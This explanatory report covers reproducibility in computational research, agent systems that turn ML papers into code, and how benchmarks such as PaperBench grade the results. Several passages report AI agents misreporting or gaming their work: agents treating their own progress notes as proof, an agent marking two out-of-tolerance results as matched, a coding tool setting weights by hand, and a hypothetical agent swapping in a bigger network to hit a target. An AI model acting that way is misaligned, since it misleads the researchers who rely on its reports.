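# AI agents that implement research papers: reproduction, authorship and accountability for the code

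## What it means to reproduce a computational result

A large share of published research depends on computer programs. A paper may report a method's accuracy or a policy's effect as a number calculated with code that most readers never see. Reproducing such a result means computing it again and checking whether it holds. Researchers have done this for decades, and agents built on large language models now do it too, with success that varies widely from task to task.

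An agent here is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a command or some code, an ordinary program runs it and returns the output as text, such as an error message or an accuracy figure, and the model writes its next command in response. An agent can thus read a paper, write a program for the method, run the experiments and compare its results with the published ones. The meaning of that comparison depends on which kind of reproduction the agent attempted, and researchers distinguished between these kinds before such agents existed.

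### Rerunning, reimplementation and replication

Suppose a paper proposes a new way of training a program to spot diseased leaves in photographs. It reports 92% accuracy on a public collection of 10,000 photographs, compared with 88% for the standard method.

A second team might start by *rerunning* the work, which means downloading the original code and photographs and running the code on them. If the result is 92%, the published number did come from this code, which rules out a typing error or an invented figure. However, a rerun would not reveal a mistake in the code itself. For example, if the script accidentally let some of the test photographs into the training set, the rerun would repeat that error and give 92% again.

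*Reimplementation* means writing a new program from the paper's description, without looking at the original code, and running it on the same photographs. The new program is unlikely to contain the same mistake, so getting 92% again would be evidence that the method as described gives that result. If the team gets 85%, it cannot tell at first whether the error is in the paper, the original code or its own code.

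In a *replication* the team photographs other leaves, perhaps in another country, and tests whether the new training method still beats the standard one. The exact figure of 92% matters little here. The claim could fail even if the original code has no errors, because the method's advantage might have depended on something about the original photographs.

Researchers have never agreed on what to call these activities. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required that a colleague be able to rebuild every figure in his doctoral students' theses with a single command. Writers on epidemiology later reserved "replication" for studies with new data. Political scientists tended to use "replication" for everything, and in 2009 the machine-learning researcher Chris Drummond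 swapped the meanings of the two words with little justification. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose publications award badges to papers with checked results, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016 and then reversed itself, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. Some machine-learning authors, including Raff and Farris (2022) in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, kept ACM's 2016 usage.

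| What the second team does | ACM until May 2020 | ACM since May 2020 | Raff and Farris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the authors' own code | replicates | reproduces | replicates |
| Writes its own code | reproduces | replicates | reproduces |

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers on reproducibility and sorted them into eight concerns, from rerunning code to the quality of data labels.

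The checks a reader can attempt depend on the *artifacts*, which are what the authors release besides the paper: code, data, settings, and the trained weights (the numbers a model has learned). *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes a common compromise in which authors share the weights and the code that applies the model, but not the code that trained it. A reader can then confirm the final score but cannot find out how the model came to reach it.

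Hicsonmez and colleagues also used a language model to look for code behind the papers at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 40 to 50% of papers had usable training or test code. Many links did not lead to any code. Of the 2,872 papers at the vision conference CVPR in 2025, 1,962 contained an apparent code link, 1,559 of those links led to a repository, and 1,267 of the repositories held training or test code. Some of the other repositories held little more than a "readme" file. The researchers describe a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences, but their tabulated counts show a clear fall only at ICCV, from 48% in 2023 to 41%, and shifts of about two percentage points or less at the others.

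### Why a paper does not determine its code

A conference paper has a page limit, so its description of a program leaves some choices open. Two competent programmers can follow the same description faithfully and produce programs that behave differently.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares expert-written checklists for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, 8,921 requirements in all, with the text of those papers. The papers fully specified 45.4% of the requirements, partly specified 50.2% and left out 4.4%. A language model assigned these labels, only 64% of them with high confidence, and Liu and colleagues were arguing for a new format to replace the paper, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the pattern is still informative. The largest class of gap, at 26.2%, was missing hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how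 many passes the program makes over the data.

Listing the final settings does not always close that gap. The omissions listed in *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) include the ranges that authors searched, the measure they used to choose the final settings and the rule for stopping the search. In the leaf example, a team that knows the final settings for the new method but not how much the authors tuned the standard method cannot fairly recompute the four-point advantage.

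Papers document data preparation even less thoroughly. Someone has to obtain the photographs, crop and resize them, discard the blurred ones and divide the rest into training and test sets. Liu and colleagues found that papers fully specified only 5.4% of the requirements about acquiring datasets. The share was 30% for evaluation, where authors often named a measure without explaining how they computed it.

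Results also vary by chance. Training usually begins from random numbers and takes the data in random order, both of which are fixed by a starting value called the *random seed*. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained the same configuration, changing only the seed, and found a spread between runs about twice as large as the error bar that people usually quote. A one-point gap between a reproduction and the original result may therefore be due to chance. For small benchmarks, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends using at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and the spread.

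Even with a fixed random seed, results can differ depending on the hardware. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit format that has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078, but if the addition starts with 1, each small number is rounded away and the total stays at 1. Graphics processors split long sums differently depending on their type, their number and how many inputs they handle at once. In a language model, the resulting difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, which changes the text that follows.

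The team ran the same models under twelve hardware configurations, always choosing the most probable next word, which should produce the same output every time. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. Few papers would list the number of processors as an experimental setting, but it affected the results here.

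What a paper says sometimes differs from what the authors' own program does, although the discussion so far assumes that the two match. *SciCoQA* (2026) distinguishes code that follows a different logic from the text, code with an essential component that the text omits, and code that lacks a step the text describes. Such conflicts can arise without bad faith, for instance when one person writes the paper and another writes the program, or when the manuscript isn't updated after a late change to the code.

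### The record before agents

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest test of reimplementation by a human. Raff looked back on his attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement 255 papers published from 1984 onwards. He wrote all the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some latitude; for example, a 300-fold speed-up was enough to confirm a claimed 700-fold one. He reproduced 162 papers (63.5%).

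He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Readability had the strongest association, but he scored it by how many readings he needed before he had an implementation, so the score partly measures how difficult the attempt was. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were reproduced more often, and papers with more equations per page less often. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster. The year of publication made no detectable difference, which gives little support to claims of a recent crisis.

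Help from the authors made the most striking difference. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only 1 of the other 24. He concedes that a reply may also have renewed his motivation, but the gap suggests that much of the information he lacked was available only from the authors. The same problem appears in evolutionary computation, a neighbouring field, where *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) reports that only 3 of 168 papers supplied enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors.

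It is unclear how well Raff's 63.5% rate applies to other people and other papers. He chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was building, and some described well-known algorithms for which lecture notes were available. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an essay on the study in The Gradient, he nevertheless called his rate a lower bound, since specialists might succeed where he had failed. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think the rate is probably too high, because his sample leaned towards statistical methods and practice on one paper would have helped him with the next.

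For their own study, which appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), they picked the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the thirty needed data or hardware that the team could not obtain. For the other 22, team members used whatever the authors had shared and wrote the rest themselves, without contacting anyone, and stopped after 40 hours of work per paper. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers whose code and data were both public (86%) and five of the fifteen for which only the data was public (33%).

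Those percentages are based on small numbers and a generous standard. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference. The team finished every experiment for only three papers, and counted a paper as a partial success if at least one experiment agreed. The table in the conference version lists one paper as a full success although the team had completed only one of its ten experiments. It lists another as a partial success although 1% of its 68 experiments agreed and 10% failed.

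Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that poorly documented or incomplete code did not seem to make papers harder to reproduce, while a mismatched dataset or an undescribed split between training and test data turned up only in papers they failed to reproduce. The finding about data is plausible. The finding about code is partly a result of the study's design, because nearly all the code problems on their list could be found only in papers that had released code. There were seven such papers, and they reproduced six.

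### The dispute over released code

Raff found no significant link between the release of code and his success in reproducing a paper. This does not contradict the AAAI study, because he never opened the code. His result indicates that authors who share code apparently do not write clearer papers, while the AAAI study measured how much the code helps someone who uses it. The two measurements reflect an older disagreement about what a paper is for.

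One side follows Claerbout. Jonathan Buckheit and the statistician David Donoho, paraphrasing him in 1995, called an article about computational science "merely advertising of the scholarship" and said the scholarship itself was the software and the instructions that generated the figures. Donoho and his co-authors later answered those who wanted every check to start from scratch. They argued that if two independent programs disagree, the only way to find out why is to compare the code and data in detail, which requires both teams to have kept and shared them. Barba cites their article as apparently the first to state publicly that reproducibility depends on open code and data.

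Raff and Farris, following Drummond, take the opposite view. They consider a result that others can obtain only with the authors' own program to be ineffective science at best, because nobody has shown that the stated idea produces it. They also argue that releasing code can do harm. When a method has no released code, it spreads only if others can build it from the paper, so each adoption is also a test. Releasing code lets authors leave awkward details out of the text, and reviewers can see that the program runs without checking that it carries out the described method.

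Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 technique for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied it for years through the released program or direct translations of it. No one publicly documented until 2019 that the program's steps differ from those described in the paper. Raff and Farris suggest that if word2vec's authors had withheld the code, other researchers' failed attempts to reproduce the technique would have forced them to correct the description much sooner.

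That is a guess about what would have happened, and they admit that they do not know how to design a good experiment to test it. The example also counts against their argument, because nobody could have shown that the program departs from the paper without having the program, and failed attempts alone would have left people wondering whose mistake it was. They make a stronger, narrower point that a successful rerun shows very little about whether the published description is right. Gundersen and colleagues accept this too, despite their enthusiasm for sharing. They add that rerunning often fails, since three earlier projects that executed other people's released code repeated only 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies they selected.

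Conferences mostly encourage researchers to share code rather than require it. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that the database conference VLDB requires code, while the big machine-learning conferences invite it and let reviewers ignore it. None of these rules requires anyone to reimplement a paper. Such a rule would have been hard to imagine because of the labour alone, since Raff's longest successful attempt took him four and a half years, on and off.

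## How an agent turns a paper into running code

An agent that reimplements a paper follows much the same steps as a person, from reading the text to revising the code after a poor result. A general coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code can attempt all of them from a single instruction, while specialised systems split the work into stages and pass a written record from each stage to the next. These systems differ mainly in what the record contains, which matters because details left out of it tend to be missing from the program too.

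### Reading the paper

Most systems first convert the PDF into plain text with headings and equations, which loses anything that appears only in a diagram. Liu, Pham and Yoon (2026), in *PaperCompiler*, name this as a weakness of their system. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRepro*, give the figures to a separate agent, while a second agent summarises the problem, data and metrics and a third extracts the equations and training settings. However, they ran their tests without extra figures, so their results do not show how much the figure reader helps. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, start from the PDF's LaTeX source files. Their agent also turns the pages into images to catch claims that appear only in a plot or a table.

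The agent then lists what the program must do and which results it must reproduce. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, print one entry from such a list. It concerns elastic weight consolidation, a way of training a network on a new task without erasing what it learned before. The method adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = L_RL + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

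Here L_RL is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is one of the network's weights, θ*ᵢ is its value before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on that weight. Changing an important weight therefore incurs a large penalty. The entry quotes the formula, cites the passages it came from and divides the implementation into three tasks: compute F from the pre-trained model, add the penalty to the loss, and set λ to 10,000 by default. It also specifies where the code belongs in the program and what a reviewer should check.

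An entry like this is easy to write when the paper gives a formula. Many instructions in papers are looser than that.

### One sentence, three programs

Suppose a paper about a language model contains the sentence "we minimise the average loss". Each token (a word or part of a word) has a loss, which is higher when the model predicts that token badly. Programs process several sequences at once in a rectangular table, so they extend the shorter sequences with meaningless padding tokens.

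For example, one sequence has 4 tokens with a loss of 1 each, and another has 2 tokens with a loss of 3 each. The program pads the second sequence to length 4.

| What the program averages over | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The six real tokens | (4 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 6 | 1.67 |
| The two sequences, each with its own average | (1 + 3) / 2 | 2.00 |
| All eight positions, with padding counted as zero | (4 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 8 | 1.25 |

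All three versions run without errors and fit the sentence in the paper, but they train the model differently. Averaging over real tokens gives the longer sequence two thirds of the weight, while averaging over sequences gives each one half. Counting the padding keeps the two-thirds share but reduces the whole loss by a quarter in this batch. The reduction varies from batch to batch, depending on how uneven the sequence lengths are.

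When a paper leaves open which version of a method to implement, an agent has to pick one. It can look at the code of an earlier paper that the authors built on, or try each version and see which comes closest to the published results. If neither settles the matter, it can at least record that the paper left the choice open. The systems described below use all of these strategies, in different proportions.

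### From a plan to a set of files

Research code usually consists of many files that depend on one another, such as separate files for loading the data, defining the model and training it. Researchers most often compare later systems with Paper2Code, which Minju Seo and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its program, PaperCoder, plans the repository (the project's folder of files), analyses what each file has to do, and then writes the files. DeepCode, also from 2025, condenses the paper into a blueprint and keeps a compressed memory of the code it has already written, so that a long project fits into the amount of text the model can process at once. It also retrieves code from related projects, and checks and corrects its own output.

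Liu and colleagues, who built PaperCompiler, argue that the weak point of such systems is the free-form text passed between stages, because a later stage can ignore or simplify a plan. Their main example is a paper on universal neural functionals, which are networks that take the weights of other networks as input. The method lists every valid way of grouping a set of indices and builds one component of the layer for each grouping. PaperCoder's version kept only one grouping. The files still fitted together, so the code looked complete although most of the method was missing.

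PaperCompiler replaces the free-form plan with a specification. Each item records where in the paper a detail comes from and whether the paper states it, refers to another source for it, leaves it to be inferred or leaves it unresolved. In the averaging example, "minimise the average loss" would be a stated requirement, and the choice between the three averages would be unresolved. An item can also list forbidden substitutions, which are shortcuts that would weaken the method. The system copies long material such as prompt templates word for word, because a summary might damage it.

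Each core requirement is then assigned to one file. For iTransformer, a forecasting method that treats each measured variable as a token rather than each time step, the specification names the file and function that compute attention (the step in which tokens exchange information). It also requires the resulting table to have one row and one column per variable. A program that didn't swap the axes of the data would produce a table with one row and one column per time step instead, and might well run without an error.

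ReproAgent has a similar device, which Hu and colleagues call a contract, to prevent requirements from being dropped unnoticed. Every requirement must belong to a work package and appear in the instructions for at least one file. The finished file must refer back to the requirement, and a reviewing model must mark the requirement as passed, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the source. If any of these conditions is not met, the system opens a repair task.

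The other half of the contract is code from related projects, attached to the requirement it is supposed to support. The printed example of this half is less convincing. The snippet attached to elastic weight consolidation shows the constructor of an ordinary network layer. The system matched it on generic terms such as "in_features" and gave it a confidence of 1.0, but nothing in the excerpt computes F or the penalty. The contract guarantees that a requirement has evidence attached, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is relevant.

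PaperCompiler's specification seems to help. In a test on 90 machine-learning papers, PaperCompiler and PaperCoder used the same underlying model, and a language model scored their code from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the authors' own. PaperCompiler averaged 4.15 and PaperCoder 3.65. The judge rated 6.1% of its criticisms of PaperCompiler's code as severe, compared with 13.2% for PaperCoder's. Simplified algorithms were still the most common complaint, however, and their share fell only from 28.0% to 24.6%. Mismatches between files, which PaperCompiler is designed to prevent, became slightly more common. PaperCompiler also used about 1.7 million tokens per paper, at a cost of $2 to $8, while PaperCoder used about 1 million.

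A good specification can still lead to a bad program. When PaperCompiler implemented SEABO, a method that learns from recorded behaviour, it planned the right sequence of steps and gave each its own file. But the finished program used a dummy dataset when nobody supplied a path to the real one, and it stopped with a "not implemented" error in one of the method's main settings.

Song and colleagues see a different problem with planning everything in advance. Once an agent has written a few files, it has fixed names and made assumptions that the original plan did not foresee. Their system therefore makes a small new plan each round, based on the existing files and the errors so far. On five papers, it scored an average of 84.2 out of 100, against 82.1 for a faster mode that only chose which files to write next. The gain was larger, about 3.6 points, when a weaker model wrote the code. Detailed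 planning cost roughly $12.50 and took an hour and a half per paper, against $10 and an hour for the faster mode.

### Running and repairing the code

Before this code can run, the agent has to set up its environment, which includes the programming language, compatible versions of the libraries, the data and often a graphics processor. ReproAgent installs the libraries, checks that each file loads, then tries short test commands before longer ones. Crashes are the easier kind of fault to fix because the error message shows the agent where to look.

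A program that runs but implements the wrong method gives no such signal. ReproAgent therefore reviews the requirements separately from the test runs. When either check fails, it writes a repair ticket that lists the failed requirements, the files to change and the requirements that already passed, so that the repair does not break them. It stops after five rounds of repair on the whole repository and keeps any unresolved faults in its diagnostics.

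Hu and colleagues tested the system on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 machine-learning papers, using only the part that grades code against a rubric without running it. ReproAgent scored 73.7 out of 100 and DeepCode scored 73.5, which is effectively a tie. Each did better on ten of the papers. PaperCoder's reported score of 45.1 came from a different, older model, so the gap is weak evidence about its design.

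The model seems to matter more than the scaffolding. With Gemini-3-Flash in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReproAgent's score fell from 73.7 to 39.7. On Gemini, removing the requirement records lowered the score by another 14 points, and removing the related code instead lowered it by 18. Either way, the system scored only slightly above the 19.3 of a simple agent using the same model. For one paper about image masks, the version without requirement records produced a tidy program that left out the baselines and comparisons the authors had named. Hu and colleagues ran each configuration only once per paper, but the full system scored highest on all 20 papers, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

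By contrast, access to related code from outside projects barely changed DeepRepro's five-paper average, which rose from 84.22 to 84.28. Both studies include a paper abbreviated BaM. Without related code, ReproAgent's score on it fell from 48.5 to 20.7, while DeepRepro's stayed close to 90. A likely reason is that DeepRepro ran on GPT-5.4, a stronger model that may not need to look up the conventions that Gemini-3-Flash did. ReproAgent also uses related projects to decide how to lay out its files, so it loses more without them. Neither team tested these explanations.

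### Recovering what the paper leaves out

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the details missing from papers as tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but do not write down. Its system, PaperRepro, has a separate mechanism for each of three categories of tacit knowledge taken from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce each other's work.

Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work. For example, a paper that builds on an existing program may never mention how that program averages its loss. PaperRepro collects the cited papers that have public code, and five runs of a language model rank them by usefulness for the implementation. PaperRepro then keeps the best few and sorts the new method's components into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch.

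Somatic knowledge is the practical skill of someone who has trained many models and can tell from a log that something is wrong. PaperRepro approximates it by running the code, reading the errors and scores, and revising the code.

Collective knowledge is a field's unwritten conventions, such as the usual way to prepare a dataset. To gather it, the system groups 191 earlier papers by similarity and reimplements them. It records any pattern that recurs in at least half of a group and improves results on a separate set of papers. In one case, the first pass produced basic engineering rules, the second training tricks such as how to normalise a graph, and the third broader advice about simplifying the model.

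Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers about recommendation, time series and graph learning. They measured the gap between the agent's result and the official code's result as a share of the larger number. If the official code reaches 0.80 and the agent's code 0.72, the gap is 10%. Code that does not run counts as a 100% gap. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%. The best competing system, AutoReproduce, which also retrieves code from cited papers, averaged 34.7% with the same underlying model.

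Removing the run-and-revise step raised the gap the most, to about 50%. Part of that must come from programs that crashed, so the figure overstates how much practical know-how the step recovers. Without the collective knowledge the gap was 37 to 39%, and without the comparison with cited code it was 22 to 25%. Keeping that comparison but skipping the filter for relevant papers raised the gap to 44 to 48%. This suggests that irrelevant code harms an agent's results more than missing code does, although the filter also feeds other parts of the system.

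A more serious weakness in the measured gain is that PaperRepro revises its code using nearly the same measure as the evaluation. It compares its score with the one in the paper and stops when the gap is small enough. An agent that tries all three ways of averaging and keeps the one closest to the published figure may have found what the authors did, or it may have found an error that happens to cancel another. Better evidence comes from experts who read the code and rated how well it followed the paper's method and settings. They gave PaperRepro 8.5 out of 10 on average and AutoReproduce 6.2.

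Borrowed code also limits what a match with the paper's results can show. In the recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70% of the first draft was copied or adapted from other projects. Reimplementation is supposed to avoid repeating mistakes in the original code, but if the original authors and the agent both took their data loader from the same earlier project, the new program repeats any mistakes in it.

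### Keeping evidence for every claim

Hans and Bilionis focus on what an agent must show before anyone accepts that it has finished, while the systems described so far focus on producing good code. They found that an agent given only a prompt often stopped after part of the paper, lost track of which claim came next or treated its own description of progress as proof. Their workflow, Paper-replication, is a set of instructions and checking scripts that an existing coding agent loads. They call the task replication, but it is reimplementation as this report uses the term, because the agent never sees the authors' code.

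The agent first turns the paper's computational claims into a list of targets, such as a reported error, a curve in a figure or an equation the method should discover. It works on one target at a time and keeps its notes in files, so that it can resume after an interruption. To mark a target as matched, it needs a bundle of five pieces of evidence:

- the output itself, for instance an estimated coefficient;
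- a run record with the command, the start and finish times, any errors and a digital fingerprint of each file the run produced;
- a provenance record linking the output to the code, settings and random seed, and to the passages in the paper that justify them;
- a comparison with the paper's result, under a rule that the agent wrote down before judging the output;
- the place where the result appears in the agent's final report.

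The rule depends on the type of claim. A number must fall within a stated tolerance. For a distribution, the agent might compare the spread or the number of peaks. For a structural claim, it might check whether the same terms appear in an equation. When the paper omits a detail, the agent records the question, its assumption and the test it used. The choice between the three averages would then appear in the files as a hypothesis that a reader could find and dispute.

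A *completion gate* checks whether the whole job is finished. It opens only if every target is matched, no target is still in progress, the scripts find the records complete and consistent, and the final report exists as a PDF. The agent cannot pass the gate by declaring the job done. The scripts also compare fingerprints to catch figures copied from the paper, though they could miss an altered copy.

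Hans and Bilionis ran the workflow three times on each of four papers, using Codex with GPT-5.4. PIFT infers physical quantities together with their uncertainty. PINN-I solves equations with neural networks constrained by physical laws, and PINN-II uses such networks to discover an equation's coefficients. SINDy finds short equations that describe how a system changes over time. All twelve runs passed the gate, and the agent matched all 158 targets.

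That perfect score means less than it seems to, because the agent wrote both the list of targets and the rules for matching them. The scripts check that a rule exists and that the agent followed it. They do not check whether another scientist would consider it strict enough. The differences between runs are more informative:

| Paper | Targets in each of the three runs | Estimated median hours per run | Executions replaced, all runs | Claims judged by the same type of rule in every run |
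|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIFT | 8, 8, 25 | 2.2 | 3 | 8 of 11 |
| PINN-I | 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 | 11 | 4 of 8 |
| PINN-II | 9, 9, 15 | 6.9 | 10 | 5 of 11 |
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 1.9 | 1 | 19 of 20 |

The run with 25 targets listed each panel of a composite figure separately. In the PINN papers, one run might check a claim by whether a number fell within a tolerance, while another checked the same claim by whether the overall pattern was similar. The runs also varied in effort, with one PINN-I run needing 71 recorded executions and the other two needing 12 each.

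To avoid relying on the agent's own rules, Hans and Bilionis set fixed thresholds for 13 numerical claims, based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Over three runs, 37 of the 39 results met their thresholds. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a threshold of 1% and 16.4% against a threshold of 10%, but the agent had marked both as matched. Results that met the thresholds also varied widely between runs. The error in one coefficient of the Burgers equation, a standard test problem, was 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014% in the three runs.

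The study had no comparison group of agents working without the workflow, so we cannot tell from it whether the workflow made the reproductions better. The workflow did make them easier to check. For example, someone who doubts the 4.8% result can find the rule used to accept it.

### Training an agent by rewarding reproduction

All of these systems change the instructions and tools around the language model without changing the model. Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained the model itself in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). They built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour and one seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure from its own experiments. That is often too little for the original experiment, so the agent must design a smaller one that still tests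 the same claim.

A language model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the hidden figure. Another model, the judge, inspects the agent's code and can run it. The judge gives five scores between 0 and 1, for the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, the faithfulness of the experiment, the use of the available computing time, and honest conduct. The reward is the average of the five scores.

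Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, to write code. It was trained on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. It made eight attempts at each task, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to make attempts that scored above the average for that task more likely and the others less likely. Because a single attempt can involve many steps, the judge also estimated how much each step contributed.

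Faraday's average score beat those of both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working alone in its usual coding tool, on 73% of the training tasks. It also beat both on 60% of 68 tasks it had not trained on, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Across all 68, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds of automatic optimisation barely narrowed the gap. One task required training a network to produce a periodic signal. When training failed, Faraday's coding tool tried to set the weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked.

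The 60% figure is the fairer one, but it depends on the same type of judge that supplied the reward. Faraday may have learned to reproduce papers better, or partly to produce what this judge scores highly. To check this, Falck and colleagues asked researchers to rank some of the attempts. The judge's agreement with the researchers was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.30, but these tasks were unusually contentious because they were chosen from those on which two versions of the judge disagreed. In a second study, researchers preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, where chance would give about 14. But the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead in all 41, so the study cannot show that people would prefer Faraday on a typical task.

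Researchers who wrote four of the original papers also looked at Faraday's version of one of their figures. They praised a "nice and clever toy task design" and found one implementation closer to the paper's equation. But they complained of "unnecessarily convoluted code" and thought a test problem was probably too easy.

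## What counts as a faithful implementation, and how it is graded

The researchers' mixed comments on Faraday suggest that code can do well by one standard and badly by another, so a grade means little unless the grader says what it measures. Graders of reimplementations apply three main standards. The code should carry out the method the paper describes, which is what *faithful* means here. It should pass tests, which are small programs that run part of the code on a known input and compare the output with an expected value. It should also reach the number the paper reports.

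### The right number and the right method

Tests are easy to run, but a program that implements the wrong method can pass them. For example, three different programs fit the sentence "we minimise the average loss". A tester might give each program two sequences of four tokens, with a loss of 1 per token in one sequence and 3 in the other, and expect an average of 2. All three programs pass, because their results differ only when the sequences have different lengths. Sequences of four and two tokens would distinguish them, but to set the expected result, the tester must already know which average the authors meant.

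Reaching the published number is usually harder, but a program can do it without using the paper's method. In the leaf example, suppose an agent cannot get above 89% with the new training method, so it swaps in a larger network and reaches 92%. The paper's claim was about the training method, and the agent has shown only that some program can score 92% on these photographs. That should not count as reproducing the claim, even if the scores match exactly.

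An implementation can depart from a paper's procedure and still be faithful, for example by computing the same loss with a faster formula. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by setting a target number and a tolerance in advance and accepting any faithful implementation that reaches the target within that tolerance. A language model traces how the run produced its result.

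A faithful program can also fail to match the published result. Suppose accuracy in the leaf example varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and a grader accepts anything within one point of the published 92%. Both the published figure and the new one vary this way, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.8, or about 1.1 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a faithful program will fail about 38% of the time. A tolerance of three points would cut this to about 1%, but it would also accept 89%, only one point above the standard method's 88%.

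It often makes more sense to check the comparison that supports the paper's claim than to check whether each figure matches. A team that gets 90.5% with the new method and 86.5% with the standard one has reproduced the published four-point advantage, even though both scores differ from the paper's.

### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades the code and the results separately, then combines the grades into one score. It uses 20 papers from the Spotlight and Oral categories of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The team excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from people, and papers too vague to reimplement. They then contacted the researchers behind 42 papers, and those behind 20 agreed to help.

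The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which its authors clarify points the text leaves open, which makes the task easier than working from the paper alone. The agent may search the web but may not look at the authors' code, and it does not see the grading criteria. It must submit a repository with a script that reruns all its experiments. The evaluators run this script on a fresh machine so the judge can tell computed results from numbers the agent typed in.

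Each paper has its own rubric, which two research engineers drafted and one of the paper's authors corrected. This took many tens of hours per paper. The rubric is a tree that starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, and divides it into smaller ones until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final criteria, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

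The criteria are of three kinds, and one of the papers, about predicting which examples a language model will forget when it is updated, supplies an example of each:

- *Code development* criteria ask whether the source code appears to implement something correctly, such as generating a model's predictions on a particular test set and grading them by exact match.
- *Execution* criteria ask whether the script actually ran something, such as evaluating one version of the forecasting method in every configuration and recording the scores.
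- *Result match* criteria ask whether the output agrees with the paper, for instance whether removing one term from the method lowers its average score in every set-up.

The result criterion in this example concerns the direction of an effect. The instructions also told agents that graders would look for the paper's general trends and allow a reasonable margin of error. PaperBench therefore handles a faithful program fairly well when its result differs slightly from the paper's.

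### How a rubric becomes a score

The judge gives each final criterion a 1 or a 0. A parent's score is the weighted mean of its children's scores:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of one child and wᵢ is its weight, which reflects the child's importance to the paper, not its difficulty. The calculation is repeated up the tree, and the score at the top is the score for the whole attempt.

Suppose a rubric for the leaf paper has three branches. The code branch has a weight of 2 and contains four equally weighted criteria, of which the agent meets three, so it scores 0.75. The execution branch has a weight of 1 and scores 1 because every experiment ran. The results branch also has a weight of 1, but it scores 0 because none of the results agree with the paper. The total is:

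(2 × 0.75 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 2.5 / 4 = 62.5%

The agent has earned almost two thirds of the marks without reproducing a single result. Because the criteria in the code branch have equal weights, an agent that fails the criterion for the new training method loses no more marks than one that fails the criterion for a minor plotting script. Starace and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the tree, which does not specify exactly which criteria depend on which others. So an agent could implement the wrong method, run it to the end and still earn some of the marks for execution.

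Partial credit is meant to make small improvements show up in the score, but such a score can diverge widely from success. In another field, *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports that only 47 of 792 agent runs (5.9%) passed a strict check of the final answer, while 725 of 770 runs (94.2%) had a rubric score above zero. The rubric scores still gave some indication of success, with a correlation of 0.36 with the rate at which repeated runs passed.

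### The judge and the first scores

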